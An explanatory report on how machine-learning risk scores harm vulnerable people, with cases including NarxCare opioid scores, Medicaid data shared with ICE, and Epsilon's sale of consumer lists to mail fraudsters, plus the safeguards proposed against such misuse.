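# Machine-learning risk scores for vulnerable people: documented harms and safeguards against misuse

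## How a risk score works, and how the same score can help or harm

A risk score is a number that a machine-learning model gives a person to express how likely some outcome is, such as fraud, an overdose or a serious illness. The model is a formula that a computer derives from past cases, whereas older systems followed rules that officials wrote by hand. Welfare agencies, hospitals, insurers, lenders and courts use these scores to select a few people when there are too many for staff to examine individually. Many of the people they score are vulnerable, meaning that poverty, illness, disability, age, addiction or migration status makes them less able to avoid or contest a harmful decision. A high score can lead to a phone call from a nurse, or to an investigation, a refusal or a higher price, depending on how the organization uses it.

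### From past cases to a flag

To build a model that produces risk scores, a developer starts with records of people whose outcomes are already known. Each record contains a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict, such as whether an investigator found fraud or a patient stopped coming to the clinic. It also contains features, which are the information the model uses to make its prediction, such as age, income, diagnoses or missed appointments. During training, a computer adjusts the model's formula until its results match the labels as closely as it can. The label is often a proxy, a measure that stands in for another. For example, police files record arrests rather than crimes, so a model of "reoffending" predicts re-arrest.

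The deployer, the organization that uses the model to score people, then enters the features of someone whose outcome is still unknown and receives a score, usually between 0 and 1. To act on the scores, the deployer either flags everyone above a set threshold or ranks people by score, and staff select the top hundred or the top tenth.

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper about a software toolkit for auditing such models, describes a large US city that wanted to offer preventive help to people who cycle through its jails, emergency rooms and homeless shelters. It had places for 150. The team took ten years of criminal-justice data, narrowed it to around 400,000 people with repeated contacts, built over 3,000 features and trained several hundred models to predict who would reoffend within six months. They trained each model on the years before a given date, tested it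 on what came after, then moved the date forward by six months and repeated the process. Of the 150 people whom the chosen model ranked highest, 73% reoffended. The figure was 43% for the city's existing rule, which ranked people by how often they had been in contact with the system, and would have been 4.4% for random selection.

### Four outcomes and four error rates

A model can be right or wrong both when it flags someone and when it doesn't. Suppose that in a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, the predicted outcome is true for 2%, which is called the base rate. The model flags 80% of the true cases and 10% of everyone else.

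| | Outcome true (2,000 people) | Outcome not true (98,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (11,400) | 1,600 true positives | 9,800 false positives |
| Not flagged (88,600) | 400 false negatives | 88,200 true negatives |

Only about 14% of the flags are right, even though the model is not especially bad. One tenth of a very large group is more people than four fifths of a small one, and the same arithmetic applies wherever the outcome is rare. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this model classifies 89.8% of people correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly without identifying anyone who has the outcome.

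Four error rates come out of the table. They differ in the group of people over which one counts the mistakes.

| Measure | Counted among | Mistake | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | people for whom the outcome is not true | flagged | 9,800 of 98,000, or 10% |
| False discovery rate | people flagged | outcome not true | 9,800 of 11,400, or 86% |
| False negative rate | people for whom the outcome is true | not flagged | 400 of 2,000, or 20% |
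| False omission rate | people not flagged | outcome true | 400 of 88,600, or 0.5% |

A vendor could advertise the 10% and a critic could denounce the 86%, though both figures describe the same 9,800 people. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for its own developers, links each measure to a question an affected person might ask. An innocent person might ask how likely they are to be wrongly accused, which is the false positive rate. Someone refused a subsidy might ask what share of those refused were eligible, which is the false omission rate.

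Some of these measures are also easier to obtain than others. A fraud department that investigates every flag can calculate its false discovery rate by counting the investigations that find no fraud. To calculate the false negative rate, it would need to know who committed fraud unnoticed, and the City of Amsterdam points out that data on those people are much harder to find.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If a stricter threshold in the invented example flagged 50% of the true cases and 2% of the others, it would produce 1,000 correct flags and 1,960 wrong ones. About a third of flags would be correct, but the model would miss 1,000 people instead of 400. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to people after they are flagged.

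### The same flags under two actions

Suppose first that the outcome is a serious illness and that the model's flag leads to the offer of a free check-up. The 9,800 people wrongly flagged either lose an hour at the check-up or decline it. The errors mostly harm the 400 people the model misses, who go without care they needed. This is assistive use, in which a person with a high score is offered something.

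The same numbers could apply to a score that predicts benefit fraud and triggers investigations, as Rotterdam's score for welfare recipients did. The 9,800 would then be honest claimants who must hand over bank statements and explain their households to an inspector, perhaps while their payments stop. The 400 would be people who committed fraud at the public's expense without being caught. Punitive use means acting on a high score by investigating, refusing, charging or reporting the person.

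Saleiro and colleagues use this difference to derive a rule for choosing what to measure. An auditor should compare groups on false positives if the action can hurt people, using the false positive rate or the false discovery rate, and on false negatives if it mainly helps them, using the false negative rate or the false omission rate. The rule is one branch of their "fairness tree", a chart of questions that leads to a measure. They developed the tree with policymakers after early users of the toolkit complained that it offered many measures and no guidance on which to use.

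To compare groups, an auditor divides a group's error rate by a reference group's and checks whether the ratio lies between τ and 1/τ, where τ is a tolerance the auditor sets. With τ at 0.8, ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass. The city project used its model to offer help, so the team looked at the people the model had left out. They rejected the false negative rate because the project had only 150 places. At a base rate of 4.4%, about 17,600 of the 400,000 people would reoffend, so even a perfect model would reach fewer than 1% of them. The false omission rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6, which is well outside the accepted range.

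The tree led to a measure that was formally right for an assistive use, but here it revealed little about the model. When a programme reaches 150 people out of 400,000, almost everyone goes unflagged, so a group's false omission rate nearly equals its base rate. Choosing a different 150 people could not have changed the 5.6% figure much. Readers of such an audit should therefore check how many places there were before looking at the ratio.

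Sorting an action into one of the two classes can also be hard. In *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems* (Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng, 2023), a workshop on the fairness tree, participants filled in a grid of who gains and who loses from each of the four outcomes. For diabetes screening, an unnecessary test is roughly neutral for the patient but wastes the programme administrator's money. The administrator may therefore care most about false positives while the patient cares most about false negatives, and the tree provides no way to choose between them. Ghani and colleagues describe the tree as a starting point for a conversation that includes the people affected.

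Offering help to the wrong person can also do harm. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of scores that warn universities which students may fail, notes that a wrong "at risk" flag uses up an advising slot that a struggling student needed, and may stigmatise the student who gets it. Saleiro and colleagues examined a similar case, a score that selected police officers for extra training or counselling because they seemed likely to have a harmful encounter with the public. They audited that score for both wrong flags and missed cases, which seems sensible whenever the people selected might not welcome the help.

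The tree is best read as advice on where to look for harm, because finding a gap between groups does not establish that an agency should force it closed. Some measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ between groups. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. For example, an agency could equalise false negatives by missing more of the people it currently finds.

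### Dual use and three routes to harm

A score or dataset is dual-use if it can be used both to help the people it describes and to harm them. For example, when a pre-trial score predicts that a defendant will miss a hearing, one court could detain the defendant and another could help them get there, even if both courts used the same features, label and score. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that institutions neglect the second option because detention fits a predictive approach more easily.

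Harm can come from reuse, which means using a score or dataset for a purpose other than the one it was made for. Suppose a health service lends its check-up score to an insurer. The code stays the same, but the 9,800 people whom the score wrongly flags are now refused insurance instead of being invited to an unnecessary check-up. The health service's audit does little to help them, because its staff rightly focused on people the model missed. They had little reason to worry about false positives, and may have deliberately set a low threshold that produced more of them.

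An inaccurate score can also cause harm, even when its purpose never changes and everyone means well. The label may measure the wrong thing, the features may reflect past prejudice, or the population may have changed since the model was trained. Better data and more testing can reduce this harm.

Testing a score's accuracy does not protect people when the score is used to exploit them. Suppose that a lender predicts which customers are about to run out of money and sends them an advertisement for its most expensive loan. Each improvement in the model would send the advertisement to more people in trouble and fewer people who are not. The score would look excellent on all four error rates. Only a limit on what the lender may do with the prediction protects the customers, so the purpose of a score needs to be settled before its accuracy is tested.

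### Whether to predict at all

Wang and colleagues doubt that most such systems can be justified. They criticize what they call predictive optimization, which uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then uses that prediction to make a decision about that person. The definition excludes eligibility rules that officials write by hand and models that imitate the past decisions of human assessors. Fraud scores are a borderline case, because a score for fraud in a claim already filed estimates a present fact rather than a future outcome. Wang and colleagues write that their critique applies more strongly the more closely a system matches the definition.

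They allege seven recurring flaws. A good prediction need not lead to a good decision. For example, one student may be likely to drop out because of bad grades and another because of a planned move to a different city, but extra tutoring helps only the first. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes reoffending more likely. *Prediction, Performativity and Potential Outcomes* describes the same problem for unemployed people, where a seemingly accurate prediction of high risk can become self-fulfilling. The outcome a model is trained to predict also seldom captures what the institution cares about, and re-arrest is the standard example.

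Their third complaint is that models are used on populations that differ from the ones they were trained on. The Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial score, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. If the base rate in the invented population drops from 2% to 0.2% and the model stays the same, 160 of 10,140 flags are correct, fewer than 2 in 100.

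Social outcomes are also hard to predict by any method. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a simple model with two features performs about as well as COMPAS, a commercial reoffending risk score that is used across US courts and has access to 137 features. They add that statistical adjustments cannot repair the conditions that make groups differ, and that people adapt to whatever the model measures. The remaining flaw is that appeals cost money the system was supposed to save, because a person can contest a decision only with an explanation, access to the data and someone to review the case.

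From this they conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers and deployers should have to show why a given system avoids these flaws. The public accepted these systems on promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that breaks those promises loses its justification. They ask for more justification when the consequences are severe or the person lacks alternatives, and when a system imposes burdens rather than provides opportunities, which comes close to the distinction between punitive and assistive use. The abstract of the 2024 journal version by Wang and colleagues makes a narrower claim, that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

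The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidate systems and chose eight consequential ones to check against each flaw. They found only partial or circumstantial evidence in more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, including all seven for Velogica, a life-insurance score. They blame developers' secrecy and a shortage of research, probably fairly. The secrecy is also a reason to place the burden of proof on whoever holds the data. But eight prominent systems are a weak basis for a presumption against the whole category.

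The main defence of risk scores is that somebody has to decide, and people decide badly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), cites long-standing research showing that statistical prediction often outperforms clinical judgement, because clinicians are biased and inconsistent. Judges also make errors. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that the average judge makes systematic prediction mistakes on 24% of defendants, according to the Jerusalem Post. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found in each case that the benefits came at no net public cost. But they call for more development and careful evaluation, and do not treat their figures as grounds for expanding these programmes.

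Another part of the reply is that people discriminate too. Saleiro and colleagues report that most of their models were biased, but usually much less so than the practices they would replace. Their figures only partly support this. In a project to keep HIV patients in care, a rule based on clinicians' expertise had a false omission rate of 10% for men and 6.4% for women, while the model's rates were 8.9% and 5.7%. The model missed fewer people of both sexes, but the ratio between men's and women's rates stayed at 1.56. The ratio between white and African-American patients fell from 1.39 to 1.19. The team also built these models carefully, for public agencies that wanted to help, and a score that a vendor sells to a fraud department may not do as well.

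The advantage over human judgement is also not always large. *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes figures showing that, in the median study, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. That difference matters a great deal across a million screenings, but little to one person whom the formula gets wrong. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) adds that judging predictions by their average accuracy nearly guarantees that the formula will win, because a rule fitted to past averages is designed to do well on that measure. Averages also don't show whether a refused applicant could learn the reason, or whether the action that followed the prediction did any good. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) recommends a paper that calls for evaluating the whole intervention, not only the prediction.

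Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The case for such a system therefore depends on what the alternatives are. They suggest partial lotteries among qualified applicants, and broad categories of priority that the public can debate. They also cite research in which well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, are nearly as accurate as machine learning. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who defends algorithms in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, describes a similar method, in which each applicant gets marks out of ten on a handful of criteria and the marks are added up using weights fixed in advance. Much of the evidence against unaided human judgement therefore supports a short, published points system as much as it supports a machine-learning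 score, and a claimant can check the addition in a points system.

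## Deciding what a health score may be used for

Before choosing data or training a model, an organization that commissions a health score should decide what a high score will lead to and who else may receive the result. This applies to both points systems and machine-learning scores. A doctor, a pharmacist and an immigration officer can all act on the same medical record. When an organization does not decide these things, the harm to patients ranges from a longer wait at the clinic to the risk of arrest.

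### Missed appointments

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so they often use machine learning to predict who will miss one. The label comes from the booking system, which records whether each past patient came. A receptionist who sees a high score could phone the patient the day before or arrange transport. The clinic could also book a second patient into the same slot, expecting only one of them to come.

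*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when clinics choose double booking. The usual method feeds each patient's predicted risk of missing the appointment into an optimization program. According to Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, the program looks for the timetable that minimizes a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. It does this by placing the patients with the highest predicted risk in the overbooked slots.

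An invented example shows why this works and who has to wait as a result. Suppose that two patients who each miss half their appointments share a slot, and that their absences are unrelated. Both will turn up 25% of the time, compared with 81% for two patients who each miss one appointment in ten. Double-booking the less reliable pair therefore causes much less crowding. But when one of that pair comes, the other will also be there half the time, and one of them will have to wait, which wouldn't happen if each had their own slot. The extra waiting falls on the model's false positives, the patients it flagged who came anyway.

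If one ethnic group contains more of the high-risk patients, that group gets more of the shared slots and waits longer. Samorani and colleagues found such a gap in waiting times when they combined machine learning with scheduling optimization. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), the publisher's announcement of the study, reports extra waiting time of up to 30% for Black patients. That figure is not an average for US clinics. A model can produce the gap even if it does not use race and estimates everyone's probability of attending correctly, because other features it uses, such as earlier missed visits, can differ between groups.

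Samorani and colleagues propose keeping the prediction but adding racial disparity in waiting time to the quantities the scheduling program minimizes. This penalizes schedules that save the doctor a few minutes by making Black patients wait longer. On both simulated and real-world data, the change eliminated the disparity without significantly increasing scheduling cost compared with ordinary predictive overbooking.

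That result undercuts any claim that an efficient clinic requires longer waits for Black patients. But even if double booking produces equal waiting times across racial groups, high-risk patients within each group can still share slots, and some of them miss visits because they are ill or have no car. A long wait also gives a patient a reason to stay away next time, which would add another absence to the model's training records. If the clinic uses the score to send reminders instead, wrongly flagging a patient leads to one needless phone call. A clinic that hasn't tried reminders and transport first has a weak case for double booking.

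### NarxCare and pain treatment

US states run registries of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, known as prescription drug monitoring programs. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes the company's product, NarxCare, as tools that automatically analyze registry data and give clinicians scores and charts of a patient's drug use. Over half of the states used it by 2023, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). Each patient gets several scores from 000 to 999, including a composite score for overdose risk.

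Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes the software's use broadly, as supporting prescribers and dispensers reviewing registry data. A doctor who sees a high overdose score could prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, or check whether another clinic has added a sedative. The doctor could instead cut the dose or send the patient away, and a pharmacist could decline to fill the prescription. All of these responses fit the manual's description.

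Outsiders have struggled to find out what data the scores use. Jennifer Oliva, a legal scholar, writes in *Dosing Discrimination* that Bamboo Health concedes it gathers information from health records, court records, and criminal and sexual trauma histories. But the company, then called Appriss, told the journalist Maia Szalavitz that the algorithm uses no data from outside the state registries. CSAM (2022), a society of addiction doctors in California, raised this discrepancy in a letter to the California justice department, which runs the state's registry. The company explained that it had originally designed the overdose score to be able to accept other data. Patients can ask a pharmacy to correct a wrong prescription record, but they can hardly contest a court record if they don't know whether the model uses it.

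Prescription data can mislead even when they are correct. A registry might show that five doctors prescribed controlled drugs to one person, but not whether that person was collecting drugs to misuse or had an illness that needs five specialists. A critic of the software told Medscape Medical News (2025) that the scores disadvantage people with complex chronic conditions for this reason.

Bamboo Health cites an independent, peer-reviewed validation study in its defence. It says the researchers recruited 1,523 people picking up prescribed opioids at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. One of the study's leaders called the score a useful initial screening tool for the risk of opioid misuse. The company's president went further and said the study confirmed that NarxCare helps clinicians assess the risk of "unintentional overdose death".

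Misuse and fatal overdose are different outcomes, since many people survive misuse and a person can overdose on a drug taken as prescribed. A sample of this size could also reveal little about deaths. If one patient in 1,000 died of an overdose each year, the researchers would expect one or two deaths among their participants. An initial screening tool helps a clinician decide whom to examine more closely, so the finding supports a conversation with the patient but not a refusal. As of 2023, Bamboo Health had not shown that the software reduces overdose deaths or hospital admissions, and outside researchers could not validate the algorithm themselves because they could not get its inputs.

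To judge whether a refusal is justified, a doctor would need to know the false discovery rate at the score where refusals begin. That rate is likely to be high because the outcome is rare, and at least one competing score seems to have this problem. Researchers have criticized an opioid score from the health-records company Epic for too many false alarms, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*.

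The evidence that patients have lost treatment because of NarxCare, whose score is meant to prevent overdoses, comes largely from its opponents. The Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2023, alleging that the software had denied patients access to treatment they may have needed. Lynn Webster, a senior fellow there, told Pain News Network that overestimated risk may lead doctors to force patients off their drugs or abandon them, which could make an overdose more likely. This mechanism is plausible, but these accounts don't show how many patients have lost treatment, or how often the cause was the score and not a doctor's general caution about opioids.

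The petition asked the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. Bamboo Health maintains that Congress excluded such software from FDA oversight, according to Medscape Medical News. The company also says on its website that it gives clients information about its algorithms. The exclusion covers software that advises clinicians only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so the dispute over inputs also matters legally. In July 2023 the FDA rejected the petition as outside the scope of its petition process, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The rejection left open whether NarxCare is a device. In May 2025, Medscape Medical News reported that the agency was taking comments on a citizen petition about the software and had received more than 1,000.

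A state that pays for the software could set its own rules without waiting for the FDA. It could allow a high score to prompt a conversation or an offer of naloxone, and forbid anyone to refuse or reduce treatment on the score alone.

### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the US public health-insurance programme for people with low incomes. Undocumented immigrants cannot enrol in federal Medicaid, but it pays hospitals for their emergency care, and some states cover people who don't qualify for federal funds (Axios, *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules*, 2025). Medicaid's files therefore contain the addresses of people whom Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) may want to deport.

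*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an August 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how ICE obtained these data. Since at least 2013, ICE had a policy against using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told the public that it used patients' personal information only to run its health programmes. In June 2025 CMS began sharing patient data with ICE anyway, and the two agencies signed a formal agreement in July. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to all information about all Medicaid patients, including citizens. The databases hold records on more than 78 million people, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of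 Health and Human Services*.

A group of states sued, and in August Chhabria barred ICE from using data from 20 of them for immigration enforcement. Chhabria held that the agencies had probably broken administrative law by failing to weigh the consequences of reversing a policy that patients relied on, but found nothing categorically unlawful about the sharing itself. The agencies then wrote new policies and explained them.

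In December the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the sharing to resume. ICE could receive six items about Medicaid patients who were not lawfully residing in the country: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. Judge Chhabria relied on a federal statute under which information about the identity and location of non-citizens "shall be made available" to immigration authorities on request. The main US health-privacy rules did not prevent this, because they permit disclosure for law enforcement. The order barred sharing any other data from the 22 states by then in the case, including medical records and data on citizens or permanent residents. CMS could not share even the six items if it could not separate them from the barred data.

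The agencies soon broke these limits. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes a file that CMS sent on 7 January 2026 with data on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to pause its use of the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May, Chhabria temporarily halted the sharing.

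Deleting the January file was difficult. In July the Justice Department admitted that CMS had mistakenly sent it to ICE a second time. An ICE official declared that staff had deleted the new copy and had not used it for law enforcement, but a wider search then found that half a dozen users still had the original. The official would not promise that no other version existed. ICE had also given the data to Palantir, a data-analysis company. When the states asked how officials had made sure that contractors deleted it, the answer was that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been deleted on the government's instruction.

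In the latest ruling, on 3 September 2026, Judge Chhabria said ICE cannot have Medicaid data on immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, from Becker's. The judge was also sceptical about letting ICE see data on people with Temporary Protected Status and people in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme for those who came to the country as children. Chhabria ordered the two sides to agree on the wording of the limits.

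How ICE uses the addresses is less certain, because the most detailed accounts come from the press. 404 Media's *ELITE* (January 2026) describes a Palantir tool of the same name, based on internal ICE material and testimony from an official. The tool shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* names the Department of Health and Human Services, the parent department of CMS, as one source of the address data. Fortune (2026) asked Palantir and ICE's parent department how ICE uses the tool, and neither responded. The court filings establish that Palantir received the January file, but not that the file was ever used in ELITE.

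A confidence score estimates how likely a person is to live at an address. It doesn't predict behaviour, but it can affect the people at that address much as a risk score does. Police may use it to find the home of someone they want, and if the score is wrong, officers may arrive at the home of a family who moved in later. A hospital could use the same estimate to decide where to post an appointment letter.

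### Naming the action and the recipients

Anyone who commissions a health score can begin by writing down exactly what staff will do when they see a high one, such as "phone the patient the day before." "Support the review of registry data" is too vague. The instructions should also rule out some actions, because the harmful ones are often cheaper. Double booking an appointment costs a clinic less than paying for the patient's taxi, and an insurer that uses a tool such as nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing care may save more by ending payment than by planning a good discharge. If nobody has budgeted for the helpful action, the score does not yet have a purpose that justifies building it.

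The named recipients of a score or dataset should include everyone who may receive a copy. Copies can reach the software vendor, the vendor's contractors, other agencies and anyone with a court order. In the Medicaid case, ICE could not say with confidence where all the copies of one file were, which suggests how little control an agency has over a file after sharing it. Answering a narrow request is safer than handing over a table that contains the answer along with millions of other records. Under Chhabria's rule, CMS must send nothing if it cannot separate the permitted items from the rest. This would be a good design requirement for any health database.

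### Purpose limitation and what can override it

CMS's assurance to patients was a form of purpose limitation, the principle that an organization should collect personal data for a stated purpose and not later use it for an incompatible one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes this a legal duty but lets member states restrict it for reasons such as public security and the prosecution of crime. The principle directly addresses reuse, because patients give information on the understanding that it will serve their care and have not consented to anything else.

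In the Medicaid case, the limit was only an agency's policy. Chhabria noted in August 2025 that it was not clear CMS could have kept the policy if the immigration authorities had objected. When ICE later wrote its new policy, it considered undocumented patients' reliance on the old one but gave their interests "little to no weight". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this reasoning sufficient under a standard that gives agencies wide leeway.

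A contract can bind a vendor more firmly than a policy binds an agency. A hospital can forbid the vendor to sell a score or combine it with other data, and can sue if it does either. But a contract cannot override a statute that compels disclosure, and a legislature can pass one after patients have enrolled. Tennessee did this in 2026, requiring its health department to give immigration authorities identifying information on roughly 400 seriously sick and disabled immigrant children in a healthcare assistance programme. Three doctors who treat some of the children sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the reports days before they were due to begin (Hall, 2026, *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now*).

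Courts can also step in too late. In June 2026 a federal judge struck down a database for checking citizenship, in which federal agencies had combined and repurposed the private information of millions of Americans. Xinhua's *U.S. judge blocks Trump administration's database of Americans' private information* (2026) reports that several states had already used it to remove eligible citizens from their voter rolls.

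An organization should ask its lawyers who could force it to disclose a score, as well as whether it may keep the score private. If an agency that patients fear could force disclosure, the organization cannot safely promise confidentiality. It can protect patients more reliably by collecting less data and by deleting scores once staff have acted on them. For instance, it could avoid recording immigration status where neither treatment nor payment depends on it.

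### Whether people will avoid care

Patients who fear where their records will go can dependably protect themselves only by staying away. In July 2025, senior Medicaid officials from California, Washington, Maryland and Delaware and representatives of healthcare providers submitted declarations that, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describe widespread fear in immigrant communities, people leaving Medicaid, and less use of emergency and preventive care. Judge Chhabria relied on the states' evidence in finding that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm, and wrote that the new use of the data threatened to disrupt Medicaid significantly.

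This evidence makes it likely that some people avoided care, but it gives little idea of how many. The officials worked for states that were suing, and wrote only weeks after the sharing began. It is also hard to tell from their declarations whether people feared data sharing or immigration raids in general. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* warns that immigrant families and their citizen relatives may become less likely to seek care, but it does not measure whether they did. The injunction might allow a better test because it covers data from only 22 states. Researchers could compare changes in enrolment and visits among immigrant families in those states with changes elsewhere, although many families may not know which rules apply to them.

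An organization planning a health score can ask patients beforehand whether they would still seek care if they knew who might see the score. Avoiding care can harm patients' health and make the score less accurate. Patients who stay away have fewer recorded diagnoses and lower bills, so a model that uses health spending as a stand-in for illness would rate them as healthy.

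## Keeping financial data from being used to target or exclude people

Almost nobody can avoid leaving records of what they buy, owe and pay. Companies use these records to decide whom to approach with an offer, and landlords and lenders use them to decide whom to turn away. Someone with a poor credit history may be refused a flat and also be targeted with an expensive loan or a fake prize.

### Predicting who will answer an offer

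A response model ranks people by how likely they are to respond to an offer. The marketer trains it on people who received an earlier offer, labelling each by whether they replied with an order or a payment. The features are mostly past transactions, such as what a household bought by post, how recently and for how much. The marketer then scores people who have not yet received the offer and writes to those with the highest scores.

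Suppose 1% of a million households would answer a letter, each letter costs 50 cents to send, and each reply brings in $20. Writing to everyone costs $500,000 and brings in $200,000. If a model can find 100,000 households of which 5% would answer, writing only to them costs $50,000 and brings in $100,000. The model turns a $300,000 loss into a $50,000 profit, whether the sender is selling seeds or running a fraud.

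The label records that a person replied, but not why. People who order from a seed catalogue mostly like gardening, while people who send $20 to claim a prize that doesn't exist mostly believed the letter. A model trained on the prize replies will find others who resemble those victims. It can do this without data on age, loneliness or dementia if buying habits reflect those things. Each payment also counts as another success, so a victim's score tends to rise with every fraud. An addicted gambler who takes up every free bet looks like an excellent customer for the same reason. The model does more harm when its predictions are right, because the people who reply lose money and those who don't just throw the letter away.

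### Epsilon's lists

Epsilon Data Management, one of the world's largest marketing companies, sold this kind of prediction to about 2,000 clients at a time. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2021), the criminal charge against the company, concerns a unit that served clients who sold goods by post and brought in about 1% of Epsilon's revenue. Between 2008 and 2017, the unit's staff also sold lists to dozens of clients they knew were fraudulent.

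Some of these clients sent letters in which a psychic claimed to have had a vision about the recipient and offered personal services for a fee. Others told thousands of people that each had won a large sweepstakes prize and could collect it by paying a small fee. Others made deceptive offers of car warranties, dietary supplements and government grants. Epsilon's staff called the senders "opportunistic" and the people on the lists, who were often elderly and vulnerable, "opportunity seekers".

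The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022), which charged two of the employees, explains how Epsilon made a list. A client paid and usually supplied data on its existing customers. Epsilon then modelled the client's list primarily on data from other clients in the same industry. When the client sent false prize letters, this otherwise sensible method meant that the training data came from the victims of similar companies. Some of the names came from legitimate businesses and charities with many elderly members, who had no reason to expect that a donation would expose them to fraud.

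Epsilon admitted that the unit sold data on more than 30 million consumers to fraudulent schemes. Most of those people probably never paid anything, because the figure counts everyone whose data Epsilon sold. One client bought nearly 100 lists and used them to take more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people, according to the Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. The average loss was only about $109, but Epsilon's data showed that the scheme had defrauded more than 12,000 of them over 20 times each.

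The staff had plenty of warning. New clients generally sent in samples of their letters. In 2016 a vice-president congratulated the sales manager David Lytle on a "really shady signing". Prosecutors alleged that the same vice-president had raised a concern about one astrology client in around 2010. The unit's head, Robert Reger, allegedly replied that someone else would take over the account if the vice-president dropped it. The vice-president kept selling to the client until a federal court ordered the client to stop its mail fraud in 2014. In 2015 Lytle offered a prospective client a model built from its list of victims.

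In 2017 Lytle noticed that a new sweepstakes client used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and that it claimed more than 178,000 customers despite having registered its name within the previous 60 days. Lytle told the account executive to keep the client on a "short (receivables) leash" to limit Epsilon's losses if the authorities shut the client down. The unit sold the client 5,000 names and later another 24,000. The Department of Justice also alleged that the pay of Reger, Lytle and the vice-president depended partly on the unit's sales.

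Under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Epsilon accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. In return, prosecutors put the charge on hold for 30 months and agreed to seek its dismissal if the company complied. By September 2024, the compensation scheme had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims.

A jury later convicted Reger and Lytle of conspiracy and multiple counts of fraud, and in September 2024 the court sentenced them to 120 and 48 months in prison. The NonProfit Times' *Ex-Epsilon Executives Found Guilty In Fraud Case* reports that another former vice-president, Steven Fritz Kessler, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Reger and Lytle have appealed. Konieczny (2026) reported in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* that, at the hearing in January 2026, the judges questioned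 the government's conspiracy case against the former business manager.

KBM Group, another marketing company, agreed in 2021 to pay $42 million over charges similar to Epsilon's, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day*.

### Betting customers and consent

Prosecutors could use fraud law against Epsilon because its clients were criminals. A licensed betting company sells a lawful product, so an addicted customer's complaint about its marketing needs a legal basis other than fraud. In the British case *RTM v Bonne Terre*, that basis was mainly consent.

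A Sky Betting and Gaming customer, known in court as RTM, described himself as a "recovering online gambling addict", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). Between 2017 and 2019, the company placed cookies, small files that record a person's activity online, on his devices or browser. It also processed his personal data, profiled him for marketing and sent him targeted offers. RTM sued for compensation, arguing that all this was unlawful and had led him to gamble more and lose more money.

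In 2021, The New York Times reported that Sky Bet or its data suppliers had access to one customer's banking records, mortgage details and location, along with a detailed record of their betting. After the customer stopped gambling, the company's software labelled them someone to "win back". A model also estimated how much they would be worth if they started again, which for a person recovering from an addiction would be a relapse.

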